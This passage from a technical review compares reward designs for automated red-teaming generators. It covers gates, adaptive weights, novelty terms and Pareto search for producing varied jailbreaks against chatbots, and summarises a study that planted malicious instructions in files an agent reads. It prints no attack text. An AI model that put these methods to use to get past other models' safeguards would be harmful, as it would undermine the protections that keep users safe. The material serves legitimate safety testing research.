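The team passes each of these scores through a sigmoid. For similarity to the seed, a cosine similarity of 0.55 becomes a factor of 0.12, 0.75 becomes 0.5, and 0.95 becomes 0.88. For novelty, an average attack in the batch gets 0.5. If the batch has a standard deviation of 0.1, an attack one standard deviation above the average gets 0.92, and an attack one standard deviation below gets 0.08. Small differences in distance can therefore greatly change the reward.

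This makes padding attractive. Suppose a repeated attack has a success score of 0.8 and a novelty factor of 0.1, for a product of 0.08. If arbitrary extra text raises the novelty factor to 0.6 without affecting success, the reward rises sixfold to 0.48. Beutel and colleagues added the length factor to discourage this:

| Length | Before rescaling | Factor used |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or less | 0.993 | 0.997 |
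| 150 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 200 or more | 0.007 | 0.503 |

They rescale the factor to between 0.5 and 1 because a term close to zero harms training and because they consider length less important than the other aims. Without rescaling, the padded attack would earn 0.003, but so would any long attack with the same scores, including one with a new idea. A generator that starts out writing long attacks would then get almost no information about which ones work.

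The floor also limits how much the size factor can discourage padding. With that factor at about 0.5, the padded copy still earns 0.24, three times as much as the plain copy. Padding raises the reward whenever it more than doubles the novelty factor. A lower floor would discourage padding more but weaken the signal from long attacks.

The results on jailbreaks, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target, compare several complete designs:

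| Generator | Average distance between attacks | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prompted with the seed | 0.24 | 1% |
| Success and length only | 0.02 | 96% |
| Hong and colleagues' weighted sum | 0.08 | 69% |
| Product, trained on single attacks | 0.11 | 89% |
| Product, trained on sequences with style novelty | 0.14 | 79% |

The full product lowers success by 17 percentage points compared with the simplest reward, but produces much greater variety. The loss matters less if a tester needs only one success per goal. When only the best attack in each sequence is counted, the success-only generator and those trained on sequences all reached 100 per cent. However, this figure relies on the moderation score, and most of those attacks missed their assigned goal.

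The comparison with the weighted sum is weak evidence for multiplying the reward terms. Hong and colleagues' generator had no seed or goal-specific judge in its reward, and its success rate varied by 42 points either way over three runs. In a separate test with one run per configuration, rewarding closeness to the seed increased variety much more than the goal-specific judge did. The seeds may therefore explain as much of the improvement as multiplying does.

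### A gate on success

A gate gives the generator credit for one term only when another passes a threshold. Suppose an attack with a success score of at least 0.4 earns its novelty minus half its size, and any other attack earns nothing. A then earns 0.05, B 0.40, C nothing and D 0.30. B wins, as it does with the product, but the result depends on where the designer puts the threshold:

| Success threshold | Winner | Reward |
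|---|---|---|
| up to 0.1 | C | 0.85 |
| above 0.1, up to 0.45 | B | 0.40 |
| above 0.45, up to 0.8 | D | 0.30 |
| above 0.8, up to 0.9 | A | 0.05 |

A threshold is easier to explain than a weight, since a tester can say how reliable an attack must be to deserve attention. Success beyond the threshold earns no extra reward, so there is no incentive to perfect an attack that already works. However, an attack just below the threshold earns no more than one that never works.

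The gate also needs an estimate of how often each attack works. If the judge returns only a yes/no flag from a single attempt, B passes on 45 per cent of attempts and earns 0.40 each time, for an average of 0.18. D passes on 80 per cent and averages 0.24, so D wins instead. On average, the gate is now multiplying the other terms by the success rate. To apply the intended threshold, the tester has to repeat each attack or use a judge whose grades reflect reliability.

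### A threshold for the average attack

Zhao and colleagues argue that a tester has little reason to prefer a reply rated 0.96 for toxicity to one rated 0.83, especially since the classifier makes mistakes. Their generator, DiveR-CT, therefore maximises novelty, together with the usual KL and entropy terms, while keeping the average success score at or above a chosen threshold. A second constraint limits gibberish.

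To train under the success condition, they turn it into a term with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

novelty reward + λ × (success score − threshold)

After each batch, λ rises if the attacks fell short of the threshold and falls if they exceeded it. Leaving out a cap and a small momentum term, the rule is

new λ = λ × exp(0.2 × λ × (threshold − average success score))

With a threshold of 0.7 and λ at 1, an average score of 0.5 raises λ by about 4 per cent, and an average of 0.9 lowers it by about as much. The team also divides the combined advantage by one plus the sum of the multipliers, so a large λ shifts the balance towards success without making the whole update larger.

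The four attacks show how a constraint on average success differs from a gate. Suppose the goal is to maximise novelty minus half the size, with an average success of at least 0.4. A generator that writes only B meets the constraint and scores 0.40. A generator that writes C four times out of seven and D the other three also has an average success of 0.4, because D's higher success rate offsets C's lower one, and it scores 0.61, the highest score possible under the constraint.

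B again doesn't get the highest reward because, for any given λ, the reward is a weighted sum. C and D tie at 0.93 when λ is 0.79. C scores highest just below that value and D just above it, so the reward pushes the generator to switch between them as λ changes.

Zhao and colleagues observed such swings in training. The average success score repeatedly rose above the threshold and fell below it, and λ followed after a short delay. They suggest that the swings help because each period below the threshold lets the generator leave an old group of attacks and return to success with new ones.

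The reward doesn't quite match the argument for treating scores of 0.96 and 0.83 as equally good. If λ is above zero, the higher-scoring attack earns an extra 0.13 × λ. Only a threshold applied to each attack would treat the two equally.

In the main experiment, they matched the success rate of each version of DiveR-CT with a version of Hong and colleagues' fixed-weight reward:

| Reward | Setting | ASR | Variety of wording | Vendi score |
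|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 0.3 on success | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.083 |
| Adaptive | threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.128 |
| Fixed weight | 0.4 on success | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.084 |
| Adaptive | threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.123 |
| Fixed weight | 1.0 on success | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.076 |
| Adaptive | threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.110 |

The adaptive reward produced more distinct attacks at every level of success. The success rates also came close to the thresholds, although this is not guaranteed, because the threshold applies to the average score while the success rate is the share of scores above 0.5.

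Most of DiveR-CT's gain in Vendi score over the fixed-weight reward comes from its conditions rather than its nearest-neighbour novelty measure. Without that measure, DiveR-CT still scored 0.117 at a threshold of 0.7, compared with 0.084 for the fixed-weight reward at the same success rate. The condition on gibberish contributed little, since replacing it with an ordinary reward term lowered the score only from 0.123 to 0.120.

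A fixed weight equal to the final λ would have the same ideal optimum, so the changes in λ during training may be what increases variety, as the team's idea of small resets implies. A run with λ held at its average value would test this, but the paper doesn't include one.

The adaptive weight is most useful when the target changes. Against two harder targets, Llama 2 and Llama 3 chatbots, the fixed-weight generator's success rate dropped sharply at its usual setting. It could still earn novelty rewards from failed attacks, and successes were too rare for their reward to outweigh those. In that situation, DiveR-CT's multiplier rises until success has enough weight in the reward, and its attacks were both more successful and more varied than the fixed-weight generator's.

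If a robust target produces too few real failures, a generator required to reach a set level of success can do so only by exploiting the judge's errors. The six published examples of DiveR-CT's attacks on the two Llama chatbots are harmless nonsense, yet the classifier rated the replies between 56 and 99 per cent likely to be toxic. Six examples are too few to show how common such errors were, but they cast doubt on the success rates against these targets.

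Zhao and colleagues checked for this problem on the original, weaker target by scoring the attacks with a second classifier not used in training. DiveR-CT's attacks held up better than the fixed-weight generator's at all three levels of success. The main text and the appendix name different classifiers for this check, which makes the result harder to interpret. Target models fine-tuned to refuse DiveR-CT's attacks also resisted standard attack sets better than models fine-tuned on the other generators' attacks.

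### Why a tight size limit restricts novelty

When size and novelty use the same distance, keeping attacks close to an original also keeps them close to each other. There may then be no attacks that are both close enough to the original and different enough from each other, in which case no rule for combining the terms can help.

Suppose x and y are two altered versions of an original o, each at most a distance e from it. Going straight from x to y can't be longer than going by way of o, a property of distance known as the triangle inequality:

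d(x, y) ≤ d(x, o) + d(o, y) ≤ e + e = 2e

With a size limit of 0.1, two attacks on the same original can be at most 0.2 apart. If every archived attack starts from the same original and obeys the limit, a new attack on it that also obeys the limit can have a novelty of at most 0.2, whether the score uses the nearest neighbours or the whole archive. This would rule out B and C, which have a size of 0.1 and novelty of 0.45 and 0.9. D exceeds the limit with a size of 0.8, so only A would remain, whichever rule combines the terms.

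Few attacks can even get close to the limit of 2e, because they would have to lie on opposite sides of the original. For n attacks and ordinary straight-line distance, the average distance between pairs is at most

e × √(2n / (n − 1))

The bound follows from treating each attack as a vector from the original. The squared distances between all pairs add up to n times the sum of the vectors' squared lengths, minus the squared length of the vectors' sum. This total is at most n²e², and dividing it by the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, gives the square of the bound. The bound is 2e for two attacks, 1.46e for sixteen and about 1.41e for a large number.

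Cosine distance needs a different formula because it doesn't obey the triangle inequality. The angle between two attacks is at most twice the largest angle between an attack and the original. If the size limit is a cosine distance e of no more than 1, the two attacks can therefore be at most

4e − 2e²

apart. Roth and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.8 to the original text, which is a distance of 0.2, so two accepted paraphrases of one text could be up to 0.72 apart. At a similarity of 0.96, near the level at which RL-ATTACK kept its altered chatbot prompts, the cap is only 0.16. A novelty weight that works for attacks written from scratch may have almost no effect there. Dividing novelty by its cap would restore the scale, but it wouldn't create any more room for different attacks.

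A designer can leave room for novelty under a size limit by measuring the two differently. Changing a few words can replace one strategy with another, so a reward can limit the number of edits and still favor new strategies. For altered programs, it could limit the number of bytes changed and favor new kinds of change.

Beutel and colleagues avoid most of the conflict between closeness to the seed and novelty by rewarding closeness only in the first attack of a sequence and novelty only in the later ones. In the version that rewards style, they also remove the goals from the embedding before measuring novelty, but not before measuring closeness to the seed. The first attack can therefore stay near its seed while the later ones move away from it, but only the judge and the length factor in the reward then limit how far they go.

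## What different reward weights do in experiments

The formulas for combining reward terms determine which attack gets the highest reward, but a generator may never learn to write that attack. Experiments that change a weight or remove a term show three ways training can go wrong. The generator repeats a few attacks that work if novelty has too little weight, and writes unusual attacks that fail if it has too much. Training can also become unstable, and the generator then loses its ability to attack or gives very different results in repeated runs.

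| Failure | Success rate | Variety | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | high | low | raise the novelty weight |
| Novel failures | low | high | lower the novelty weight or add a gate on success |
| Unstable training | very low or erratic | can be anything | repeat the run and check the learning settings before changing the weights |

Tava's experiments, which had no novelty term, show repetition on its own. The other two failures are harder to tell apart, because both lower the success rate.

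### Raising the diversity weight

Song and colleagues varied the weight on diversity in CoFiBreak while keeping the success term the same. Their generator writes a group of 28 conversations for each goal, and each conversation gets the advantage

A = A_success + λ_strat × A_strat + λ_local × A_local + λ_global × A_global

A_strat is higher for strategies that are uncommon in the rest of the group. A_local increases with an attack's distance from the nearest other attack in the group, and A_global increases with its distance from the 16 nearest attacks in an archive. Both distances exclude the goal. The team normalises each term before adding it.

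An attack receives the three diversity terms only if it has the right format and its success score exceeds 0.45. The success score is the reply's relevance to the goal, multiplied by the average of its harmfulness and level of detail.

In the sweep, the team scaled all three diversity weights with one multiplier, m, setting λ_strat to m and the other two to 0.3m. They then tested each generator on 30 HarmBench goals, with five attacks per goal.

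| m | ASR@5 | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 30 of 30 |
| 0.7 (main setting) | 93.3% | 28 of 30 |
| 1.5 | 73.3% | 22 of 30 |

With m at 1.5, the attacks were still much more varied than with no diversity reward, so the generator had moved towards attacks that were novel but failed. The two-goal gap between the first two rows could easily be chance, since the paper reports no repeat runs, but the drop to 22 goals is less likely to be chance.

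It may seem odd that success falls at all, since failed attacks get no credit for diversity. The likely reason is the normalisation. Among the attacks that pass the gate, each diversity advantage averages zero, so a success that resembles the others gets a negative one. Suppose half the group succeeds and half fails, with success advantages of +1 and −1. A success that is one standard deviation below average on all three diversity terms then has a total advantage of

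1 − (m + 0.3m + 0.3m) = 1 − 1.6m

A repetitive success scores +0.60 when m is 0.25, −0.12 when m is 0.7 and −1.40 when m is 1.5, while a failed attack scores −1 at every m. Once m exceeds 1.25, the update therefore discourages the repetitive success more strongly than the failure. Song and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they do report a clearer loss of success when m exceeds 1.

### Moving or removing the gate

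The same 30 goals show what the gate contributes. The last column gives the average distance between attacks on the same goal.

| Success threshold | ASR@1 | ASR@5 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (described as no gate) | 41.3% | 86.7% | 0.3214 |
| 0.3 | 62.7% | 93.3% | 0.2699 |
| 0.45 (main setting) | 66.7% | 93.3% | 0.2594 |
| 0.6 | 56.7% | 86.7% | 0.2682 |

Without the gate, the attacks were more varied, but the number of successes fell from 100 to 62 out of 150. This is the clearest case of novel failures in these experiments. The distance measure includes all five attacks on each goal, including failed ones, so some or all of the added variety may come from the failures. A tester who needs only one success per goal would have succeeded on just two fewer goals.

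If the 150 attacks were independent, the difference between two settings would have a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points. The true standard error is probably larger, because attacks on the same goal tend to succeed or fail together. The 25-point effect of removing the gate is much larger than 5.6 points, but the ten-point difference between thresholds of 0.45 and 0.6 may be noise.

Removing individual diversity terms gave a less expected result:

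| Term removed | ASR@1 | ASR@5 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 93.3% | 0.2594 |
| Strategy | 57.3% | 90.0% | 0.2350 |
| Distance from the archive | 59.3% | 86.7% | 0.2227 |
| Distance within the group | 54.0% | 83.3% | 0.2138 |
| Both distance terms | 60.0% | 93.3% | 0.1770 |

The success rate fell each time the team removed diversity terms, whereas it should have risen if diversity simply competed with success. Exploration during training may help the generator find attacks that work, as Hong and colleagues suggested for their harder targets. But the success rate fell less when both distance terms were removed than when either one was, which is hard to explain except by chance. The comparison also favours the main setting if the team chose it because it did well on these goals.

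The trade-off between success and variety can be abrupt. In a separate test with λ_strat at 1, raising λ_local from 0.2 to 0.3 slightly increased both. Raising it to 0.4 increased the distance from 0.28 to 0.32 but cut ASR@1 from 53.3 to 36.0 per cent.

A stronger generator may need more weight on diversity to avoid repetition. With the same reward weights, a generator built on the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 succeeded on 44 per cent of attempts, with an average distance of 0.224. One built on the 14-billion-parameter version succeeded on 78 per cent, but the average distance fell to 0.193.

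The training set-up can also affect diversity more than the diversity term does. In *TriPlay-RL*, removing the diversity penalty lowered the diversity score from 0.588 to 0.514, while removing iterative training lowered it to 0.156.

### The same diversity term in two training runs

Padmakumar and colleagues added a diversity term to the rubric rewards they use to train their general-purpose generator. Before training, they had the generator, Qwen3-8B, write a reference set of attacks. During training, the diversity term was higher for attacks with lower average cosine similarity to that set. The success and diversity terms had equal weight.

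The term helped in one configuration and coincided with a complete collapse in another:

| | Improved | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Target, also used as judge | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
| Passes through the training data | 1 | 3 |
| Reward for no usable attack / failure / success | −0.2 / 0 / 0.2 | −0.2 / 0 / 0.2, or 1.0 for success |
| Success on training goals | slightly lower | extremely low |
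| Success on new goals | higher | not reported |
| Variety among successes | higher | not reported |

In the run that improved, successful attacks were more varied than those from either the untrained generator or the same training without the term. But when the researchers read samples, they couldn't identify any new features in the attacks.

The collapsed run added the term to the settings that had worked best without it. The paper is inconsistent about the success reward in those settings, giving 0.2 in the appendix on diversity and 1.0 elsewhere. An attack could make up for failing if its average similarity to the reference set were 0.2 lower under the first value, or 1.0 lower under the second.

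Neither figure supports the idea that too much weight on novelty fully explains the collapse. If both runs used 0.2, the run that improved gave novelty the same weight relative to success. If the collapsed run used 1.0, its diversity term had only a fifth as much influence relative to success as in the run that improved. The runs also differed in target, judge and length of training, and the team ran each configuration once. They call the collapse inexplicable and suggest that more tuning might prevent it. On this evidence, the collapse is better classed as unstable training than as a case of novel failures.

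The diversity reward also has the same weakness as a fixed strategy dictionary. Its reference set never changes, so the generator can keep repeating one attack that differs from those in the set without losing any of the reward.

### Large bonuses in agent testing

Overweighting success can be as much of a problem as overweighting novelty. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on GPT-4o-mini that could use files, email, the web and a command line. They planted malicious instructions in files the agent would read, then used the Go-Explore algorithm to search for user requests that would lead it to follow those instructions. Go-Explore saves the states it reaches, returns to less-visited ones and tries variations from there.

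The team distinguished findings, which are alerts from a security rule, from verified attacks, in which an injected instruction demonstrably caused a dangerous action. Between 70 and 90 per cent of findings were false positives. To steer the search towards verified attacks, they scored states as follows:

score = 10 × new state + 5 × alerts + 10 × secret reached + 20 × filter bypassed + 100 × verified attacks + 75 × high-severity results + 150 × critical results

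A verified attack with a critical result therefore adds 250 points, compared with 10 for reaching a new state. The effect of the bonuses depended on how the search decided whether two states were the same:

| Basis for comparing states | Bonuses | Findings | Verified attacks | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names, arguments, outputs and messages | no | 16 | 0 | 84 |
| Tool names, arguments, outputs and messages | yes | 1 | 0 | 7 |
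| Tool names only | no | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Tool names only | yes | 18 | 0 | 136 |

The team describes the change between the first two rows as a 94 per cent collapse in exploration. That figure is the fall in findings, from 16 to 1, though tool calls fell by a similar 92 per cent. In the last two rows, the bonuses increased activity but produced 18 false positives and no real attack. At 5 points per alert, those false positives are worth at least 90 points, almost as much as one verified attack.

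Bhatt and colleagues conclude that such bonuses are harmful in every setting they tried, but this is too strong because their results varied widely with the random seed, which fixes the chance choices in a run. Over five seeds without bonuses, the search that used the full comparison produced 16, 0, 1, 4 and 2 findings. The 94 per cent figure compares the run that produced 16 with a single run with bonuses, which produced one. Compared with the other four seeds, one finding would have been a fall of at most 75 per cent, no change or an increase.

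It is also doubtful that the reward weights caused the first two runs to differ. Neither run contained a verified attack, so neither should have earned the 100-point bonus. Unless the search awarded the severity bonuses to unverified alerts, the rewards in the two runs differed little or not at all, and chance is the simplest explanation for their different results.

The experiment supports the team's advice to average over several seeds. The team's averages settled after three or four seeds, but this was for one ordering of five seeds, and a noisier test would need more.

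### Novelty rewards in one implementation

Differences in code can also be mistaken for differences in reward. To avoid this, *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt five generators with the same learning algorithm, PPO. All five used GPT-2 to generate attacks and a version of GPT-2 as the target, with 50,000 queries per run and three seeds per setting.

| Generator | Novelty reward | Control on gibberish |
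|---|---|---|
| Success only | none | fixed penalty |
| Reply diversity | distance between the target's replies | fixed penalty |
| Hong and colleagues | distance from earlier attacks, and low word overlap | fixed penalty |
| Zhao and colleagues | distance from the nearest earlier attacks, and low word overlap | limit with an adaptive weight |
| CALM | rarity of each partly written attack | limit with an adaptive weight |

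The benchmark recalculates every attack's diversity against the final archive, because early attacks look more novel when the archive is nearly empty. To get an overall score, it excludes gibberish and multiplies each remaining attack's toxicity by its diversity.

No generator scored above 0.5, but the reward from Zhao and colleagues outperformed both the success-only reward and the one from Hong and colleagues. CALM found highly toxic attacks faster than Zhao and colleagues' generator, but its attacks were less varied. CALM's reward gives feedback on every token, which may help when successes are rare.

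Zheng and colleagues attribute the advantage of Zhao and colleagues' reward to its adaptive weight. But that generator also compared attacks with their nearest neighbours, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. The benchmark's version also left out the minimum level of success that defined the original method. Zheng and colleagues fixed the novelty weight at 1 for every method except CALM, which had 0.1. The rewards have different ranges, so other weights might have changed the ranking.

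The benchmark is more informative about unstable training. Collecting 256 attacks before each round of updates worked better in most tests than collecting 64 or 128, because a larger batch represents the policy more accurately. With 64 attacks per round and updates on 32 at a time, training was too unstable for the benchmark to include the results.

Adaptive weights can also cause instability. Under the usual rule, a badly chosen learning rate makes the weight on the gibberish limit swing widely. Zheng and colleagues replaced that rule with one that moves the weight towards 1 when the generator breaks the limit and towards 0 when it doesn't. The weight changed more smoothly, and since it can't exceed 1, it can't overwhelm the success term.

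Hong and colleagues' generator did about as well without the KL penalty as with it, although the paper also calls the penalty necessary. The generator did much worse only when the team also removed low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. Either the penalty or LoRA alone may be enough to prevent a collapse at this scale.

Finally, the team tried a new novelty reward, the logarithm of the distance to the kth nearest earlier attack. Halving that distance lowers the reward by 0.69, whether the distance falls from 0.2 to 0.1 or from 0.02 to 0.01. If the reward were the distance itself, it would fall by 0.1 and 0.01, so the logarithm penalises near copies much more heavily. The new reward clearly beat those of Hong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues on film reviews and roughly matched them on following instructions. However,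 the benchmark measures diversity with the same formula, which gives the new reward an advantage.

### Searching for variety first

A designer can change the reward weights during training instead of looking for one set that works throughout. *ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) argues that earlier generators that reward curiosity spread their attempts too evenly and produce varied attacks with little effect, while those that find toxic attacks stay close to them and lose variety.

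Their remedy is to train in two stages. The first rewards only novelty, with 60 per cent of the weight on meaning and 40 per cent on wording, and then paraphrases the results. The second starts from those attacks and uses the reward

R = w_tox × R_tox + w_nov × R_nov

R_tox is a sigmoid of the toxicity score, centred on a threshold that rises during training. A moderately toxic reply therefore earns a useful reward early on, but later only a more toxic one does. The novelty term starts at half strength and reaches full strength in the second pass through the data. A KL penalty, which gradually weakens, keeps the generator near the first-stage policy.

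The toxicity score is the highest among several replies to the same attack. If an attack has a 10 per cent chance of a toxic reply, the chance of getting at least one toxic reply in five attempts is 41 per cent. The reward therefore favours attacks that sometimes cause a severe failure, even if they usually don't work.

To choose among saved versions of the generator, Lee and Lee use the harmonic mean of average diversity D and average toxicity T:

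HM = 2 × D × T / (D + T)

With D at 0.9 and T at 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary average, so a generator that does well on only one measure scores poorly. But the harmonic mean doesn't show whether the same attacks are both novel and toxic. A generator that writes toxic repeats half the time and harmless novelties the other half could average 0.5 on both measures, which gives a harmonic mean of 0.5. Calculating the harmonic mean for each attack before averaging would show that the attacks are not both.

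In the main comparison, diversity is one minus Self-BLEU:

| Generator | Diversity | Toxicity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 0.534 | 0.158 | 0.244 |
| CALM | 0.768 | 0.610 | 0.680 |
| ToxiPrompt | 0.970 | 0.651 | 0.779 |

ToxiPrompt did better on both measures, which suggests that the earlier generators could have produced more varied attacks without succeeding less often. But the diversity measure covers only wording, so the attacks could still rely on the same few strategies. Some of the published examples also mix languages, which would lower word overlap on its own. At test time, ToxiPrompt picks the most toxic of several candidates that meet a novelty minimum, so some of its lead may come from selection rather than training.

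Lee and Lee also removed parts of the method one at a time. Each removal lowered both variety and toxicity, and the largest drops came from leaving out the reward weighting or the training. None of these tests trained a generator on both terms in a single stage, so they don't show that separating the stages caused the improvement. The paper reports no sweep of w_tox and w_nov.

### Success, novelty and size together

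None of these experiments varies the weights on success, novelty and size together. CoFiBreak's reward has no size term, and RedRFT limits attacks to ten tokens. ToxiPrompt changes its KL penalty over time, but on a fixed schedule.

Two studies of driving systems come closer. Corso and colleagues combine all three elements in one reward but keep the penalty for improbable disturbances fixed. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) searches for pairs of similar inputs near the boundary between correct and faulty behaviour. It combines distance from the archive and distance within the pair into one quality score, and treats closeness to the boundary as a separate objective. This design has no weight between success and the other two aims, so it can't show the effect of changing one.

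Testing the weights jointly is feasible on small models. In a plain weighted sum, only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking, so a designer can fix the success weight at 1 and vary the other two. Five values of each, with three seeds per combination, would take 75 runs. Zheng and colleagues' runs took between 30 minutes and an hour on one graphics card, so 75 of them would take about two to three days. Padmakumar and colleagues needed about 15 hours for a single pass through the training data on two machines with eight processors each, and 75 runs of that length would take nearly seven weeks.

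Until someone runs such a test, designers should be cautious about reusing a novelty weight from a reward without a size term, because the same weight could lead the generator to make larger changes.

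## Keeping a set of different attacks instead of maximising one score

A tester who can't justify a particular set of weights can avoid choosing one by having the search keep a collection of different attacks, instead of training towards the attack with the highest reward. This still requires other choices, such as which objectives to compare or which kinds of attack to keep apart, and those can also narrow the results.

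### Sorting attacks into Pareto fronts

A Pareto search compares attacks in pairs on each objective instead of combining the objectives into one number. One attack dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The attacks that no other attack dominates form the Pareto front.

*A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) introduced the best-known algorithm of this kind, NSGA-II (Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II). The following example uses attacks A, B and C from the earlier comparison of reward formulas and two new ones, E and F. All five change the input by the same amount, so only success and novelty matter.

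| Attack | Success | Novelty | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | infinite |
| E | 0.8 | 0.15 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 | 1.81 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | infinite |
| F | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2 | infinite |

NSGA-II starts with non-dominated sorting. F is worse than B on both objectives, so B dominates it. Among the four attacks other than F, any attack with higher success has lower novelty, so none dominates another and all four form the first front. F is the only attack left, so it forms the second front.

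Attacks on the same front are then ranked by crowding distance, which measures how much empty space surrounds each one. For each objective, the algorithm takes the gap between an attack's two neighbours, divides it by the range of that objective on the front, and adds up the results:

- E: (0.9 − 0.45) / 0.8 + (0.45 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 1.00
- B: (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.8 + (0.9 − 0.15) / 0.8 = 1.81

NSGA-II gives the attacks at the ends of a front an infinite crowding distance, so it selects them first from that front. If there is room for three attacks, it keeps A, C and B. An equally weighted sum would have ranked B (0.90) below E (0.95), and no weights could have ranked B above both A and C.

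The algorithm picks parents by the same two criteria, recombines and mutates them, and adds the offspring to the pool. It then sorts the pool again and fills the next population front by front.

The designer chooses objectives instead of weights. Units no longer matter, because dominance depends only on which attack scores higher and crowding distance divides by the range. But the scores need to be graded. If success is recorded only as yes or no, the most novel successful attack dominates every less novel one, so the front shrinks to that attack and perhaps one more novel failure.

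Crowding distance also compares attacks only by their scores. Two attacks with different strategies but the same success and size look like duplicates, while one strategy used at five different sizes looks varied. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), a study of image-recognition networks, sorts its candidates into Pareto fronts but picks at random within a front when searching for attacks, so that the search doesn't settle early on one type. Random selection doesn't favour any one attack, but it doesn't detect repeated strategies either.

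Adding a third objective makes the sorting less selective. Suppose size counts as well, and attack D from the earlier comparison (success 0.8, novelty 0.7, size 0.8) joins the other five, which all have a size of 0.1. D's larger size counts against it, but it is better than B on success and novelty, so neither dominates the other, and five of the six attacks are now on the first front. *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (2022) proves that, on a simple test problem with three or more objectives, the algorithm keeps missing a fixed fraction of the front for a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2022) notes that a successor, NSGA-III, can provably handle a three-objective version. A tester who wants to balance success, novelty and size therefore has reason to be wary of using NSGA-II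 unchanged.

### Pareto search on images

Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono applied the idea to image classifiers in *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (2020). Their experiments used a different algorithm, MOEA/D, which gives each member of the population its own weights and so covers many trade-offs in one run. It also avoids adding the objectives. For each set of weights, it looks for the attack with the smallest value of

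largest of [weight × shortfall from the best value found on that objective]

In the five-attack example, the best success and the best novelty are both 0.9. With equal weights of 0.5, A and C score 0.40, E scores 0.375 and F scores 0.30, so B wins with the lowest score, 0.225. *MOS-Attack*, by Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), points out that this rule can reach any part of the front, but that covering the front takes many attacks and it is hard to know which weights to give them.

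In one experiment, Suzuki and colleagues minimised both the classifier's confidence in the correct label and the difference from the original image. They tested five photographs and counted similar labels as correct, so calling a tiger cat a tabby would not have been a success. In the examples they show, the classifier labelled the cat a leopard and an airliner an aircraft carrier. They also included the unchanged image in the starting population, and it stays on the Pareto front because no attack makes a smaller change. Under a single score with a heavy size penalty, the unchanged image can earn the highest reward, but here it is only one of the solutions in the set.

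Another experiment compared two measures of size, the number of pixels changed and the total strength of the change, and required the classifier's confidence in the correct label to be below 20 per cent. For a single image of 1,024 pixels, the attacks on the Pareto front changed from 15 to over 400 pixels. But the three examples in the paper all made the classifier mistake the same frog for a deer, so a wide range of sizes doesn't guarantee different failures. The search also took a lot of computation, with a population of 500 and 1,000 generations for one image. Suzuki and colleagues didn't compare the Pareto search with a weighted sum, so their results don't show that it finds better attacks.

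Objectives can also describe what makes a failure interesting. In *Butterfly Effect Attack*, Doan, Yüksel and Cheng (2022) used NSGA-II to attack object detectors in street scenes, searching for noise that was faint, caused errors, and was far from the objects affected. In one result, noise confined to the left side of a picture made the detector miss bicycles on the right. A search that scored only success and small size would not have ranked that attack above equally faint and effective noise placed on the bicycles.

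*TESTNAV* (2026) uses NSGA-II on a much smaller problem, combining four kinds of corruption, such as blur, at six levels each. It looks for combinations that degrade the model while staying faithful to the input, and gives the tester a prioritised list. There are only 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, so a tester could try them all and check what the search missed if the target takes little compute to run.

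### When a limit works better than a front

A Pareto search spends effort on attacks that the tester may never use. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues make this objection in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026), which looks for a single noise pattern that misleads a classifier on many images. They build on Gupta and colleagues (2024), who tried both a Pareto search over error rate and visibility and a search for the highest error rate within a fixed visibility limit. The search with the limit did better. Wang and colleagues name the Pareto search as the winner in one sentence, but the rest of their argument depends on the opposite. Their explanation is that making noise fainter has little benefit once it is faint enough, and that a limit lets the search concentrate on noise that is acceptably faint.

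They did not run a Pareto search of their own. Instead, they replaced the hard limit with a penalty on the excess:

fitness = error rate − λ × max(0, size − ε)

The limit ε fell from 85 to 35 during the run, and the best pattern's size fell from about 110 to about 40. The final size was slightly above the limit, which this kind of penalty allows. At first, the team always carried the best pattern over to the next generation, and the search got stuck on a large pattern from the first generation. Requiring every pattern to requalify under the new limit solved the problem.

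After 64 generations, the pattern had cut the accuracy of GoogLeNet, the classifier used in the search, from 69.8 to 40.6 per cent. Gupta and colleagues had reached 44.6 per cent after 1,408 generations, with much more visible noise. The newer method also represents and mutates the noise differently, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether penalties work better than limits, and no evidence about Pareto search.

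If there is an agreed maximum size of change, the tester can use it as a limit. If there isn't, a front is more useful because it shows how much success increases as larger changes are allowed.

Guo and colleagues take a third approach, giving a whole set of attacks one score. For each objective, they take the best value that any attack in the set achieves, and the set's score is the lowest of those values. Their objectives are up to eight measures of how close an image classifier is to a mistake. The scoring suits this problem because an attack needs to do well on only one measure to succeed. Their method outperformed running the measures separately. This scoring would be a poor way to combine success and novelty, because a set containing A and C would score 0.9, the maximum in the example, even though neither attack is both effective and new.

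### One attack in each cell of a grid

In quality-diversity search, the designer defines variety by dividing the possible attacks into cells, and the search looks for the best attack in each. In the MAP-Elites algorithm, a new attack competes only with the attack already in its cell. Two families that succeed 62 and 52 per cent of the time, like those in Tava's run, would both be kept if they belonged to different cells.

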